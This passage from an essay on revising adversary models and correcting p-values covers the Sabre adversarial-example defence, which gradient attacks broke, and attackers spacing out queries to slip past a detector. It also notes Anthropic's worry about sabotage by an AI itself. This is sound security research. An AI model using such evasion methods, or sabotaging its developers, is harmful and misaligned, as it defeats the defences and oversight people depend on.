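A model of an AI attacker can also become outdated as the attacker's abilities grow. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this growth with a "time horizon", the length of task that an AI model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes for 80% reliability on its set of hacking tasks, with a fixed limit on how much text the model could process.

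In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, a rate also given in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports. Starting from 16 minutes, the horizon would reach about 45 minutes after a year at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one.

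If both curves pass through the same point, the one with the shorter doubling time allows a stronger attacker at every later date, so the revision widens the adversary model for future cases. At earlier dates, that curve allows a weaker attacker. An analyst who also applied the new rate to old cases could therefore fail to predict some breaks that the old rate had predicted correctly.

Two models that AISI tested after February, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. AISI had not offered its curve as a forecast, but anyone who used it as one would have underestimated the attacker again. Shortening the doubling time again would fit the new results, but it would still assume a constant rate, and that assumption may be the real mistake.

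The evidence for any particular new rate is weak because the tests were too easy to show how far the two newer models had moved beyond the trend. Those models completed nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, only six of which would take an expert eight hours or more. The 4.7-month estimate, by contrast, does not depend on any one of the earlier models, since leaving one out changes it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate Lyptus Research estimate of 5.7 months since 2024.

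A longer time horizon also does not necessarily mean that more systems will be broken. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, succeeding in six of ten attempts at one and three of ten at the other, but nobody was defending those networks. An analyst who changed the prediction for a well-defended network from "holds" to "broken" because of these results would risk a false alarm.

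## Narrowing the adversary model

Unlike widening, narrowing the adversary model can correct the false alarm at system 5, because an attacker with fewer options breaks fewer systems. For the same reason, narrowing cannot correct the missed breaks at systems 6 and 7.

### What narrowing does to the predictions

Let *A*″ be the narrowed set of attacks, formed by removing at least one attack from *A* and adding none. The original model is a widening of this one, so the argument about widening applies in reverse, and narrowing cannot change a prediction from "holds" to "broken".

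Narrowing the adversary model can only change a prediction from "broken" to "holds", which happens when the analyst removes every attack that would have worked. The change corrects a false alarm if the system held, and creates a missed break if somebody broke it. As with widening, this assumes the analyst changes nothing else.

| Systems predicted to break | Missed breaks | False alarms | Score |
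|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 (original model) | 2 | 1 | 9 of 12 |
| 1 to 4 | 2 | 0 | 10 of 12 |
| 1 to 3 | 3 | 0 | 9 of 12 |
| None | 6 | 0 | 6 of 12 |

Predicting breaks only for systems 1 to 4 raises the score by one point, but the narrower model is hard to believe. It implies that attackers are too weak to break system 5, although somebody broke systems 6 and 7. Those known breaks set a minimum for the attacker's strength, and an analyst who assumes a weaker attacker has to explain them some other way.

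An analyst who narrows the model after every false alarm will eventually have one that allows only attacks people have already tried without success. That model predicts "holds" every time, so it never raises a false alarm, and its score equals the share of systems that held.

### Narrowing a claim instead of a prediction

When a designer narrows a security claim to cover fewer kinds of attackers, a successful attack outside the claim no longer counts as a failure. But an analyst who forecasts what real attackers will break cannot excuse a wrong forecast by narrowing the adversary model.

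Suppose the analyst declares the attacks on systems 6 and 7 "out of scope" and drops both cases. The score rises from 9 of 12 to 9 of 10. If the analyst also narrows the model to predict breaks only for systems 1 to 4, the score becomes 10 of 10. Narrowing the model could not have corrected the two missed breaks, but dropping the cases removed them from the record.

The chance baseline helps to show this. Answering "holds" every time is correct for 6 of the original 12 cases and 6 of the remaining 10, so the original model is still only three cases ahead. The analyst must also apply the exclusion to every case. If attackers had used the excluded ability to break systems 3 and 4 as well, the analyst would have to remove those cases too. The original model would then score 7 of 8, only one more than answering "holds" every time.

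### The Sabre dispute

In 2024 a leading security conference accepted a paper by Diallo and Patras on Sabre, a defence that filters noise out of an input before passing it to a classifier. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, against attackers who could change each pixel by at most 8/255, or 0.031. They reported that the best attacks succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the best earlier defence.

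Carlini (2024) argued in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* that some of the reported results were impossible. One figure showed over 60% accuracy on handwritten digits when an attacker could change each pixel by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Carlini (2024) explains in a blog post, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, that this attacker can turn any picture into the same grey square, because every pixel is within 0.5 of medium grey. With ten digits to choose from, no classifier can then be right more than about 10% of the time. In a test on speech, the classifier was also more accurate under attack (up to 96%) than without one (84%).

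Carlini traced the results to a bug in the evaluation. Many attacks follow the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. The evaluation had replaced the filter's gradient with a rough estimate, so the attacks searched in poor directions. When Carlini restored the real gradient, accuracy fell to 0% on both the digits and CIFAR-10, within the usual limits on pixel changes. According to Carlini, Sabre's authors accepted that this attack worked.

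They then released a version that also rounded the pixel values. They said the rounding had always been part of the defence but was too minor to describe in the paper. Carlini's next attack succeeded every time on CIFAR-10, using a classifier Carlini had trained, but only 21% of the time on the digits. In 2017, attacks on digits had succeeded even less often, 13% of the time, against rounding alone. A third version scored 0% on CIFAR-10. A fourth dropped the rounding, and Carlini reduced its accuracy to 4%.

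Sabre's authors replied in writing to an advance copy of Carlini's criticisms of their evaluation. They said the filter acts more strongly on noisier inputs and also removes noise from ordinary ones, which could explain the higher accuracy under attack. They accepted the reasoning about grey pictures in theory, but said no attack method is guaranteed to find such a picture. They had left attacks designed specifically against Sabre for future work. They also had not tested gradient-free attacks, which use only the classifier's outputs, because these "were not in the context of our threat model", which covered only attackers who use gradients.

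Carlini answered that an attacker who can compute gradients can also ignore them. Such an attacker can use every attack available to one without gradients, so testing only gradient attacks leaves out part of what the stated attacker can do. An analyst can exclude gradient-free attacks from the model, but it would then describe a strange attacker who has extra information and must always use it.

Carlini's side of this argument is more convincing, but the argument is about whether the tests were adequate. Sabre was broken either way, because all four of Carlini's attacks used gradients or approximations of them, which the narrower threat model allows.

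Carlini also reports that Sabre's authors said in private correspondence that they meant Sabre to resist only the specific attacks in their paper. This is the extreme case of narrowing, because the adversary model then allows only attacks that have already failed. Carlini objected that the paper never stated this limit and that hundreds of defences could already meet that standard.

The rounding step, by contrast, changed the system without changing the attacker. A prediction that the new version would withstand attack is therefore a separate prediction, and the original version still counts as a missed break.

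### The argument that researchers assume too strong an attacker

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that machine-learning security researchers make attackers unrealistically strong by letting them assume almost anything, and then expect defences to be nearly perfect. They blame the standard that Athalye and colleagues helped to establish, under which an attacker knows the defence and can query the classifier freely.

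Eykholt and colleagues give the example of a published attack on software that detects suspicious access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who knows the detector's inner workings and part of the access log. With 30% of the log, the attacker could still reach the target record unnoticed 70% of the time, but could hide the accesses made as cover only 25% of the time. That 30% is nearly 25,000 requests a week, and Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor would observe about 140. Somebody in the hospital's IT department might know far more, but could probably bypass the detector altogether.

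They also tested systems that monitor for attacks. Attackers usually send many slightly different versions of one picture, so a simple detector can compare each query with the previous 50. Without a detector, a gradient attack and a gradient-free attack each beat a hardened classifier in all 100 trials. With one of the detectors, the gradient attack succeeded in only 7 trials and the gradient-free attack in 13.

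Attackers who know about the detector can adapt. When they sent 35 rounds of unrelated pictures between attack queries, their successes rose to 25 and 23, and with longer gaps they almost always succeeded. Eykholt and colleagues reply that the extra queries take time and money, and that an attacker who guesses the gap wrongly will alert the defenders. That is a fair argument about attackers with a limited budget. It does not apply to an attacker who has a private copy of the classifier to practise on, and one of Eykholt and colleagues' examples is a facial-recognition company that accidentally exposed its files.

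Much of this evidence concerns the description of the system. The detector added another obstacle without changing what the attacker knew. An analyst who had studied only the classifier and wrongly predicted "broken" could correct the error by adding the detector to the description, without assuming a weaker attacker.

Attackers' actual behaviour is better evidence for narrowing the model. Eykholt and colleagues cite a study that found a few attempts to fool a working detector for phishing websites. The attackers relied on blurring, cropping and misspelling, and none used a published attack on machine learning. An analyst forecasting next month's phishing could sensibly assume the same methods. But attackers may be using simple tricks because those still work, and a better detector might push them towards stronger ones.

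Raff, Benaroch and Farris give an economic argument for the claim in their title, *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. Hardening a classifier usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on ordinary inputs, 1% of its inputs are attacks, and every attack succeeds. Its overall accuracy is then 0.99 × 95%, or 94.05%. If all errors cost the same, a hardened classifier is worth having only if its overall accuracy is above 94.05%, even before counting its higher training cost.

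This calculation depends heavily on the cost of a successful attack. If an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the company should accept losing up to about 8.7 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 0.95 when the costs are equal. Raff and colleagues recognise that attacks may cost far more than ordinary errors, for example when a fraudster moves a loan abroad. Their argument may justify spending less on defence, but not changing a prediction from "broken" to "holds", because they assume that every attack on the ordinary classifier succeeds.

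### Attackers who make mistakes

Research on security games offers stronger evidence for modeling the attacker as weaker, because experimenters tested the revised model on new cases. The defender in a security game has too few guards to protect every target, so it assigns them at random, using probabilities it chooses. The attacker learns these probabilities and picks a target. Most of the systems that security agencies had deployed assumed a perfectly rational attacker, according to *Improving Resource Allocation Strategies Against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013).

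An attacker gains a reward *R* for attacking an unguarded target and suffers a penalty *P* (a negative number) for attacking a guarded one. If a guard covers the target with probability *x*, attacking it is worth *xP* + (1 − *x*)*R* on average. A perfectly rational attacker always picks the target for which this average is highest. People in earlier experiments did not do so, and plans built for a rational attacker performed poorly against them.

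In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) replaced the average value with a simpler score, *U* = −9.85*x* + 0.37*R* + 0.15*P*. They estimated the weights from ten games played by 33 people. In their model, the probability of attacking a target is proportional to e^*U*, so the attacker favours targets with higher scores but sometimes chooses others.

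Suppose one target has *x* = 0.5, *R* = 8 and *P* = −4, and another has *x* = 0.3, *R* = 4 and *P* = −2. The average values are 2.0 and 2.2, so a rational attacker always chooses the second. The scores are −2.565 and −1.775, so the fallible attacker chooses the second about 69% of the time and the first about 31%.

A less capable attacker therefore doesn't always mean a narrower model. The rational attacker never attacks the first target, but the fallible one sometimes does. Switching to the fallible attacker thus adds attacks on targets that the old model treated as safe. Predictions can change in both directions, and the argument about the sets *A* and *A*″ does not apply.

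Nguyen and colleagues tested the new model on 100 games they had not used to set the weights. Its predicted pattern of choices was statistically compatible with the players' choices in 51% of the games, compared with 8% for an earlier model of fallible attackers that used average values. Across all their experiments, 547 people played 11,102 games.

Nguyen and colleagues also recruited current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit, and based each result on 27 experts' decisions. The experts played more rationally than paid online workers, but guard plans based on a fallible attacker still beat plans based on a rational one in all 22 games, and the margin was statistically significant in 19. This was a hard test because the researchers kept the weights from the earlier players. The plans had a smaller advantage over a cautious method that limits the damage from an attacker's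 mistakes without predicting them. Against the experts, they did significantly better than the cautious method in six games and significantly worse in three.

### Predicting where poachers will strike

Real attackers were harder to model. Nguyen (2016) describes a patrol-planning system for wildlife rangers that used the 2013 attacker model. That model assumed that rangers see every sign of poaching, that poachers' actions in one period do not affect those in the next, and that the number of poachers is known. A new model, CAPTURE, allowed for missed signs and the influence of past attacks.

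In 2017, Kar, Ford and colleagues tested CAPTURE on 13 years of records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda (*Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching*). They divided the park into squares of one square kilometre, and CAPTURE sometimes predicted that poachers would almost certainly attack 80% of them. After several repairs failed, the researchers built INTERCEPT, a set of five simple decision trees that vote on each square.

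On the 2015 data, only 13% of the squares that CAPTURE marked for attack had a recorded attack, compared with 63% for INTERCEPT. But CAPTURE marked 63% of the squares where rangers found attacks, and INTERCEPT marked only 41%. For every 100 squares with recorded attacks, CAPTURE would therefore produce roughly 420 false alarms and miss 37 attacked squares, while INTERCEPT would produce 24 false alarms and miss 59. Narrowing a model reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks, and here that trade-off was very favorable. On the 2014 data, however, INTERCEPT also marked a larger share of the attacked squares (45%, against 39%). Narrowing alone cannot achieve this, so the new method must have changed which squares were marked as well as how many.

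The voting rule gives a cleaner illustration. Kar and colleagues tried marking a square when any one of five trees predicted an attack, when most did, and when all did:

| Trees that must predict an attack | Marked squares with a recorded attack | Squares with a recorded attack that were marked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 23% | 68% |
| Majority | 63% | 41% |
| All five | 89% | 16% |

If every rule used the same five trees, a stricter rule would mark only squares that a looser rule also marked. Kar and colleagues picked the best group of trees for each rule, so the groups may differ, but the results follow the expected pattern. They chose the majority rule because rangers cannot patrol everywhere. They point out that the "any one" rule would suit a defender who can tolerate false alarms but not missed attacks.

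These percentages probably make INTERCEPT look somewhat better than it is. Kar and colleagues compared 193 versions of their models and removed about 10% of the test data because squares with the same features had different outcomes in the training data. Removing those data hides errors that any model would make. It affects INTERCEPT and CAPTURE alike, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the figures for either model.

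Some of the false alarms may also have been real attacks. Poachers hide their snares, and Gholami (2018), who extended the work to a second protected area in Uganda, points out that rangers have to search an area thoroughly to find them. If an analyst narrows the model to remove these false alarms, it could end up predicting where rangers look instead of where poachers go.

Kar and colleagues then sent rangers for a month to two areas of about nine square kilometres each, where INTERCEPT predicted attacks but rangers had seldom patrolled. Their finds included a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares, ten antelope snares and 19 signs of trespassing. They made 25 finds, compared with a historical average of 2.28 a month. Extra patrolling would probably have turned up more signs regardless of the model's accuracy. More importantly, the rangers searched only where the model predicted attacks,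 so they could not have discovered any attacks it newly missed, which are the main danger of narrowing.

### A narrower claim without a failed prediction

An organisation can also narrow a security claim when nothing has gone wrong. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the claim in its ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections against theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces). The standard applies to AI models with certain dangerous abilities, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons.

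In March 2025, Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to protect against most risks from employees, but excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The version that took effect on 14 May, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), excludes all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones. It defines a sophisticated insider as anyone, whatever their skill, who has continuing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covers employees without such access.

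The new version is strictly narrower because it excludes everyone the old one did, plus others. Anthropic (2026) calls the change "a minor revision" on its page of policy updates. It is minor if few employees can get this access, but the policy doesn't include the number.

Anthropic's reasons concern how much harm a theft would add. For weapons, it worries mainly about many people using a model without safeguards, which it thinks is more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. It thinks the employees who might be able to steal a model are too few to affect the risk much. The standard also applies to models that could replace a junior AI researcher, and for those it worries mostly about sabotage by the AI itself, which requires no theft.

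These are reasons to promise less protection, but they are not evidence that such employees would fail if they tried. Anyone forecasting whether a model will be stolen should therefore keep these employees in the adversary model. The weapons argument is also weaker if a thief shares the model, since one theft could then give many people access.

Anthropic did not cite a theft or a failed prediction, so the change did not improve any past score, but it affected what would count as a failure in future. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) records that Anthropic first applied the standard that same month, when it released Claude Opus 4. The published reasons for the change do not address whether the protections for that release would have met the March wording.

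Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and had revised it three more times by the end of May. The 2025 versions remain public, so readers can see what the change did. If an engineer with ordinary access to the weights had stolen them for personal gain, the theft would have counted as a failure to meet the standard in March 2025 but not in June 2025.

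## What the revised score's p-value is worth

The analyst moves the cutoff from system 5 to system 7, which raises the score on the twelve systems from 9 to 11. Under the coin-toss baseline, only 13 of the 4,096 possible sequences give a score of 11 or more. The usual calculation therefore gives the revised score a p-value of 13/4096, or 0.0032, compared with 0.073 for the original. A small change to the model seems to have turned a mildly encouraging result into strong evidence.

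The calculation is wrong because it assumes that the analyst fixed the model before the outcomes were known. An analyst who could rewrite any prediction afterwards would score 12 of 12 every time, even if the original predictions were worthless. The true probability of that score would be 1, but the usual calculation would give 1/4096. A p-value for a revised score has to allow for all the revisions the analyst might have made.

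### Undisclosed revisions in psychology

Psychologists have studied this problem more than security researchers have. Kerr's *HARKing* (1998) takes its title from "hypothesizing after the results are known", which means presenting a hypothesis suggested by the results as if it had come first. An analyst who published the cutoff at system 7 as the original prediction would be HARKing. Openly calling it a revision would avoid that, but the p-value of 0.0032 would be just as wrong.

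Kerr suspected that the practice does more harm than good but conceded that the question was open. Rubin (2022), in *The Costs of HARKing*, disputes the twelve possible harms that Kerr listed. They disagree about the effect on science as a whole, which doesn't change the arithmetic for a single revised score.

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) measured how much undisclosed choices can raise the rate of false positives. They simulated experiments on two groups of 20 people with no real difference between them. A single planned test with a threshold of 0.05 would wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. They then let the researcher make some common choices after seeing the data, and counted how often at least one analysis gave a p-value below 0.05.

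| What the researcher could choose | False positives |
|---|---|
| Either of two related measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add ten people per group after a failed test | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% |
| All of the above | 60.7% |

"False-Positive Psychology" also reports a real experiment with 20 students that used such choices. It appeared to show that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people almost a year and a half younger, with a p-value of 0.040.

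These percentages don't apply to adversary models, where the choices are different. For the twelve systems, however, we can calculate exactly how much each freedom matters.

### Counting the possible revisions

So far, the coin-toss baseline has treated the predictions as random. To allow for revisions, it is easier to treat the outcomes as random instead, with each system equally likely to break or hold, whatever its place in the ranking. For a model fixed in advance, this gives the same p-values as before. The p-value is the share of the 4,096 possible patterns of outcomes in which the analyst could have reached a score of 11 or more.

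If the analyst had chosen the cutoff at system 7 beforehand, 13 patterns would qualify: the one that matches the predictions exactly and the 12 that differ from them in one place.

Now suppose the analyst could have put the cutoff anywhere, from predicting no breaks to predicting twelve. That gives 13 possible cutoffs, and a pattern qualifies if it differs from at least one cutoff's predictions in at most one place.

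- In 13 patterns, the outcomes match a cutoff exactly, because every system up to some point broke and every later one held.
- In 66 patterns, one system held although a later one broke, and there are no other exceptions. The actual outcomes are of this kind, with system 5 as the exception.
- In 66 patterns, one system broke although an earlier one held, and there are no other exceptions.
- The last two groups share 11 patterns. For example, if systems 1 to 5 and system 7 broke, either system 6 or system 7 could be the exception.

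The total is 13 + 66 + 66 − 11 = 134, so the p-value is 134/4096, or 0.033. This is about ten times the naive figure but still below 0.05.

A cutoff is a fairly rigid model, because an analyst who raises it to predict a break for system 7 must also predict one for system 6. Other revisions are more flexible. An analyst might add an ability that works only against certain systems, or change the descriptions of the systems as well. If any two wrong predictions could have been corrected, an original score of 9 always becomes 11. The revised score then reaches 11 in exactly the patterns where the original reached 9, so its p-value is 299/4096, or 0.073, the same as the original's.

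A revised score can even be weaker evidence than the original. Suppose the analyst would have given the model whatever abilities it needed to correct every missed break, without creating any false alarms. Then a prediction of "holds" could never count against the model. A revised score of 11 would require only that no more than one of the five systems originally marked "broken" had held, which has probability 6/32, or 0.19.

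| What the analyst could have changed | Patterns with a score of 11 or more | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (cutoff at 7 fixed beforehand) | 13 | 0.0032 |
| The cutoff, upwards from 5 only | 84 | 0.021 |
| The cutoff, in either direction | 134 | 0.033 |
| Any two wrong predictions | 299 | 0.073 |
| Every missed break | 768 | 0.19 |
| Any prediction | 4,096 | 1 |

The same counting works with the fixed-totals baseline, which includes only the 924 patterns in which exactly six systems broke. The naive p-value is 6/792, or 0.0076. If any cutoff was open, 12 of the 924 patterns qualify, and the p-value is 0.013. If any two wrong predictions could have been corrected, the p-value is 0.121, again the same as the original score's. The open-cutoff p-value is lower than under the coin-toss baseline because most of the 134 patterns have many more or many fewer than six breaks.

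All these p-values test whether the original predictions, or the ranking behind them, had any value, not whether a cutoff at 7 is better than a cutoff at 5.

### Cutoffs in medical research

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they divide patients into two groups by the level of some substance in a tumour. *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints* (Altman, 1998) describes a method that kept appearing in cancer journals. The researcher tries each observed level as the cutoff, tests whether patients above and below it survive for different lengths of time, and reports the cutoff with the smallest p-value as "optimal". Altman suggests calling this the minimum P-value method, a name that makes the flaw more obvious.

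*TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma*, a study of a gene's activity in brain tumours, shows how large the correction can be. In one group of 104 patients, the best cutoff gave a p-value of 0.0041, which rose to 0.094 after correcting for the choice of cutoff. In another group, the p-value rose from 0.0295 to 0.498. In a third, the best cutoff made high activity look protective, though it looked harmful in the other two. If the cutoffs reflected something real about the disease, the direction of the effect would probably have been the same in all three groups.

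The correction was larger than the tenfold correction for the twelve systems, partly because a bigger group has more possible cutoffs. The same applies to an analyst who ranks a hundred systems.

### Widening or narrowing after seeing the errors

The analyst may object that they never searched through thirteen cutoffs. They saw two missed breaks, concluded that the attacker was stronger than they had thought, and tried one wider model. If the analyst could only have widened the model, 84 patterns would qualify and the p-value would be 0.021.

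But the analyst might have revised the model differently if the outcomes had been different. If systems 4 and 5 had both held and everything else had gone as predicted, the analyst would probably have narrowed the model and moved the cutoff to system 3, for a perfect score. Those patterns of outcomes count too, because the p-value is the probability of reaching such a score by the whole procedure. An analyst who would have moved the cutoff in whichever direction scored better should use 0.033, even if they calculated only one revised score.

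Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, made this argument about psychology. They accept that most researchers run a single reasonable test rather than running many and reporting the best one, but those researchers would have run a different, equally reasonable test if the data had been different. This still makes the usual p-value invalid, and the problem is harder to notice because nobody has done anything that feels like cheating.

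One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a set of experiments that seemed to show extrasensory perception. In the first, 100 students did better than chance at guessing the position of erotic pictures, but not of other pictures. The researcher, Daryl Bem, replied to critics that the hypothesis about erotic pictures came from earlier work, not from the data. Gelman and Loken believed this, but pointed out that many other results would also have fitted the theory, including scores significantly worse than chance. An adversary model is similarly flexible, because the idea that attackers are stronger than expected fits a cutoff at 6, 7, 8 or higher.

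A p-value is by definition a statement about what would have happened with other data. Gelman and Loken give this as their reason for criticising researchers over analyses they never did, which they acknowledge can seem unfair. The American Statistical Association advised in 2016 that readers need to know how many analyses a researcher ran. *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* (Gelman, 2016) argues that readers also need to know what the researcher would have done with different data, including which cases they would have left out.

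This is a serious difficulty, because an analyst who has already seen the missed breaks at systems 6 and 7 may not know how they would have reacted to two false alarms. Without a rule written beforehand, the choice between 0.021, 0.033 and 0.073 depends on the analyst's guess about what they would have done.

### Comparing the two models directly

Perhaps the analyst should ignore the baseline and test whether the revised model predicts better than the original. The two models make the same prediction for ten of the twelve systems, including system 5, which both get wrong. Their predictions differ only for systems 6 and 7, where the revised model is right.

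The standard method is a sign test, which uses only the cases where the models' predictions differ. If neither model is better, each is equally likely to be right in any one of these cases, so the probability that the revised model is right in both cases is 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4. That would be weak evidence even if the comparison were fair. For a p-value below 0.05, the revised model would have to be right in five cases out of five (1/32, or 0.031).

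The comparison is also unfair because the analyst changed the model to get systems 6 and 7 right. The revised model was certain to win on both, so the sign test provides no evidence about whether it is better. A sign test is useful only on systems that the analyst didn't use to revise the model.

The original cases do contain a little information about the cutoff, however. If the cutoff was too low, the missed breaks should lie just above it, as they do here. If the errors had nothing to do with the cutoff, they could lie anywhere in the ranking. There are 220 ways to place three errors among twelve systems. In 24 of them, moving the cutoff raises the score to 11 or more:

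- Systems 6 and 7 are both errors, and the third error is anywhere else (10 ways).
- Systems 8 and 9 are both errors, together with either 6 or 7 (2 ways).
- The same arrangements occur below the cutoff, with systems 5 and 4 in place of 6 and 7, and systems 3 and 2 in place of 8 and 9 (12 ways).

The probability is 24/220, or 0.11. That is slight evidence that the errors cluster around the cutoff, but a wrong cutoff is only one possible explanation for the clustering. Systems near the cutoff are the hardest to predict even when the cutoff is right, because a small mistake about a system's strength can put it on the wrong side. The false alarm at system 5 fits a mistake about strength better than a wrong cutoff.

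### Correcting for the number of models

When there are too many patterns to count, the simplest correction is to multiply the naive p-value by the number of models the analyst could have chosen. With 13 cutoffs, this gives 13 × 13/4096, or 0.041. The result is never too small, however closely the models are related, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities.

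The main condition is that the list of models must include every model the analyst might have chosen, as well as those they tried. The analyst must also have drawn up the list without looking at the outcomes.

Multiplying the p-value by the number of possible models can be far too harsh a correction when the models overlap. It is only slightly too harsh for the cutoffs (0.041 instead of 0.033). But if the analyst could have changed up to two predictions, there were 79 possible models: the original, 12 with one change and 66 with two. Multiplying by 79 gives 0.25, more than three times the exact figure of 0.073.

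### Simulating the best score

A computer can avoid this problem by simulating the whole procedure many thousands of times. Each time, it generates random outcomes for all the systems, revises the model by the same rule the analyst used, and records the revised score. The share of simulated scores at least as high as the real one estimates the p-value. For the twelve systems with an open cutoff, the estimate would be close to 0.033.

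White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, addressed the same problem in economics, where researchers often have only one price history and so test many models on it. White warned that a good result found this way may always be luck. White's method tests whether the best model from such a search beats a benchmark, under the null hypothesis that no model in the search does.

Simulation works only if the analyst can state the revision as a rule, such as moving a cutoff to the value that scores best. A computer cannot reproduce an analyst who reads an account of an attack and thinks of a new ability for the adversary.

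The made-up outcomes must also be realistic. Suppose systems 6 and 7 are near-copies, so either both break or both hold. Then only 2,048 patterns are possible. In 104 of them, some cutoff scores at least 11, so the p-value rises from 0.033 to 0.051. Multiplying the naive p-value by the number of models does not fix this, because that p-value was already wrong.

### Dividing a bet among the cutoffs

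E-values are another way to account for several models. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-value as a measure that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Unlike with p-values, a larger e-value is stronger evidence against the null hypothesis.

An e-value can be understood as the result of a bet. Suppose someone starts with one dollar and bets on each of the twelve systems in turn at even odds. They assume the adversary model is right 90% of the time, so they put 90% of their money on its prediction and 10% on the opposite. A right prediction multiplies their money by 1.8 and a wrong one by 0.2. If the outcomes are coin tosses, the average multiplier is (1.8 + 0.2)/2 = 1, so on average the bettor neither gains nor loses. A large profit is therefore evidence that the model predicts better than chance.

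Betting on the original model turns one dollar into 1.8⁹ × 0.2³, or $1.59. Betting on the revised model would have produced 1.8¹¹ × 0.2, or $128.54, but a bet counts only if the bettor made it before the outcome, and nobody could have known to place that one. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) uses the term "e-hacking" for trying many betting strategies on the same data and reporting only the most profitable.

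A bettor who does not know the right cutoff can divide the dollar equally among all thirteen before the outcomes are known. The result is the average of the thirteen separate results:

| Cutoff after system | Score | Result of betting one dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 11 | $128.54 |
| 4, 6 and 8 | 10 | $14.28 each |
| 3, 5 and 9 | 9 | $1.59 each |
| 2 and 10 | 8 | $0.18 each |
| 0, 1, 11 and 12 | 6 or 7 | $0.02 or less each |

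The total is about $176.5, and dividing by 13 gives an e-value of about 13.6. The average is still a valid e-value because an average of fair bets is also a fair bet, even if they all depend on the same outcomes. According to *E-values* (2019), no other way of combining e-values that treats them all alike is substantially better than averaging.

If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that an e-value reaches *k* is at most 1/*k*, since otherwise its average would exceed 1. The inverse of an e-value is therefore a valid p-value, here 1/13.6, or 0.074. This is almost the same as the original score's 0.073, but only by coincidence. It is also higher than it needs to be. An average of 13.6 is possible only if some cutoff scored at least 11, so the exact probability of an average that high under the null hypothesis is at most 0.033. Ramdas and Wang point out that an analyst who knows how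 the e-value behaves under the null hypothesis, as here, can use a less strict threshold.

The analyst has to fix the assumed accuracy and the division of the money in advance, because both affect the result. An assumed accuracy of 0.8 gives an e-value of 10.7, and 0.7 gives 5.8. Putting half the money on the original cutoff and dividing the rest equally among the other twelve would have given 8.1. Trying several of these choices and reporting only the 13.6 would be e-hacking again. Each bet also has to be fair given the results of the earlier ones, which would not be the case if system 7 always did the same as system 6.

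For twelve systems and thirteen cutoffs, exact counting is simpler and gives a smaller p-value. E-values are more useful when there are too many possibilities to count, or when the analyst expects to combine the result with later evidence, such as tests on new systems.

### Choosing the threshold afterwards

Recent work on "post hoc testing" allows an analyst to choose the significance threshold after seeing the data, but this doesn't solve the problem of having revised the adversary model after seeing them.

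This is already more than ordinary p-values permit. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (Chugg, Lardy and colleagues, 2026) describes a researcher who rejects the null hypothesis at the 0.01 level if the p-value is 0.01, and at the 0.05 level if it is 0.05. If the researcher would do the same for any p-value up to 0.10, the true rate of false rejections is 10%, whatever level they report.

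*Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (Grünwald, 2022) gives an example in which health officials test whether a vaccine works and then choose between doing nothing, vaccinating everyone over 60, vaccinating everyone over 40 and vaccinating the whole population. If the vaccine is useless, the three vaccination plans lead to losses of 20, 100 and 500 units. The officials want the expected loss in that case to be at most 1, so they choose the most drastic plan for which the p-value times the loss is no more than 1. With a useless vaccine, they choose the smallest plan 4% of the time, the middle one 0.8% of the time and the largest 0.2% of the time. The expected loss is therefore 0.8 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.6, more than twice their limit.

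The limit holds if the analyst uses an e-value instead of a p-value. Suppose the analyst chooses a threshold *α* after seeing the data and rejects the null hypothesis only if the e-value *E* is at least 1/*α*. Suppose also that a false rejection carries a penalty of 1/*α*, so a stricter threshold means a larger penalty, and that there is no penalty otherwise. The penalty then never exceeds *E*. Under the null hypothesis, *E* averages at most 1, so the penalty does too, however the analyst chose *α*. Koning (2023), in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*, shows that p-values with this property are exactly the reciprocals of e-values.

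An analyst with an e-value of 13.6 could therefore look at the result and then report a rejection at the 0.074 level. But this does not mean that only 7.4% of such rejections would be mistaken. An analyst who always sets the level at 1/*E* will always reject, even when the null hypothesis is true. The guarantee is only that very strict levels will be correspondingly rare when the null is true. *Axioms for validity* (2026) notes that researchers are still unsure whether this guarantee is the right way to extend the usual error rate. Chugg and colleagues defend it on the grounds that decision theory normally works with expected losses.

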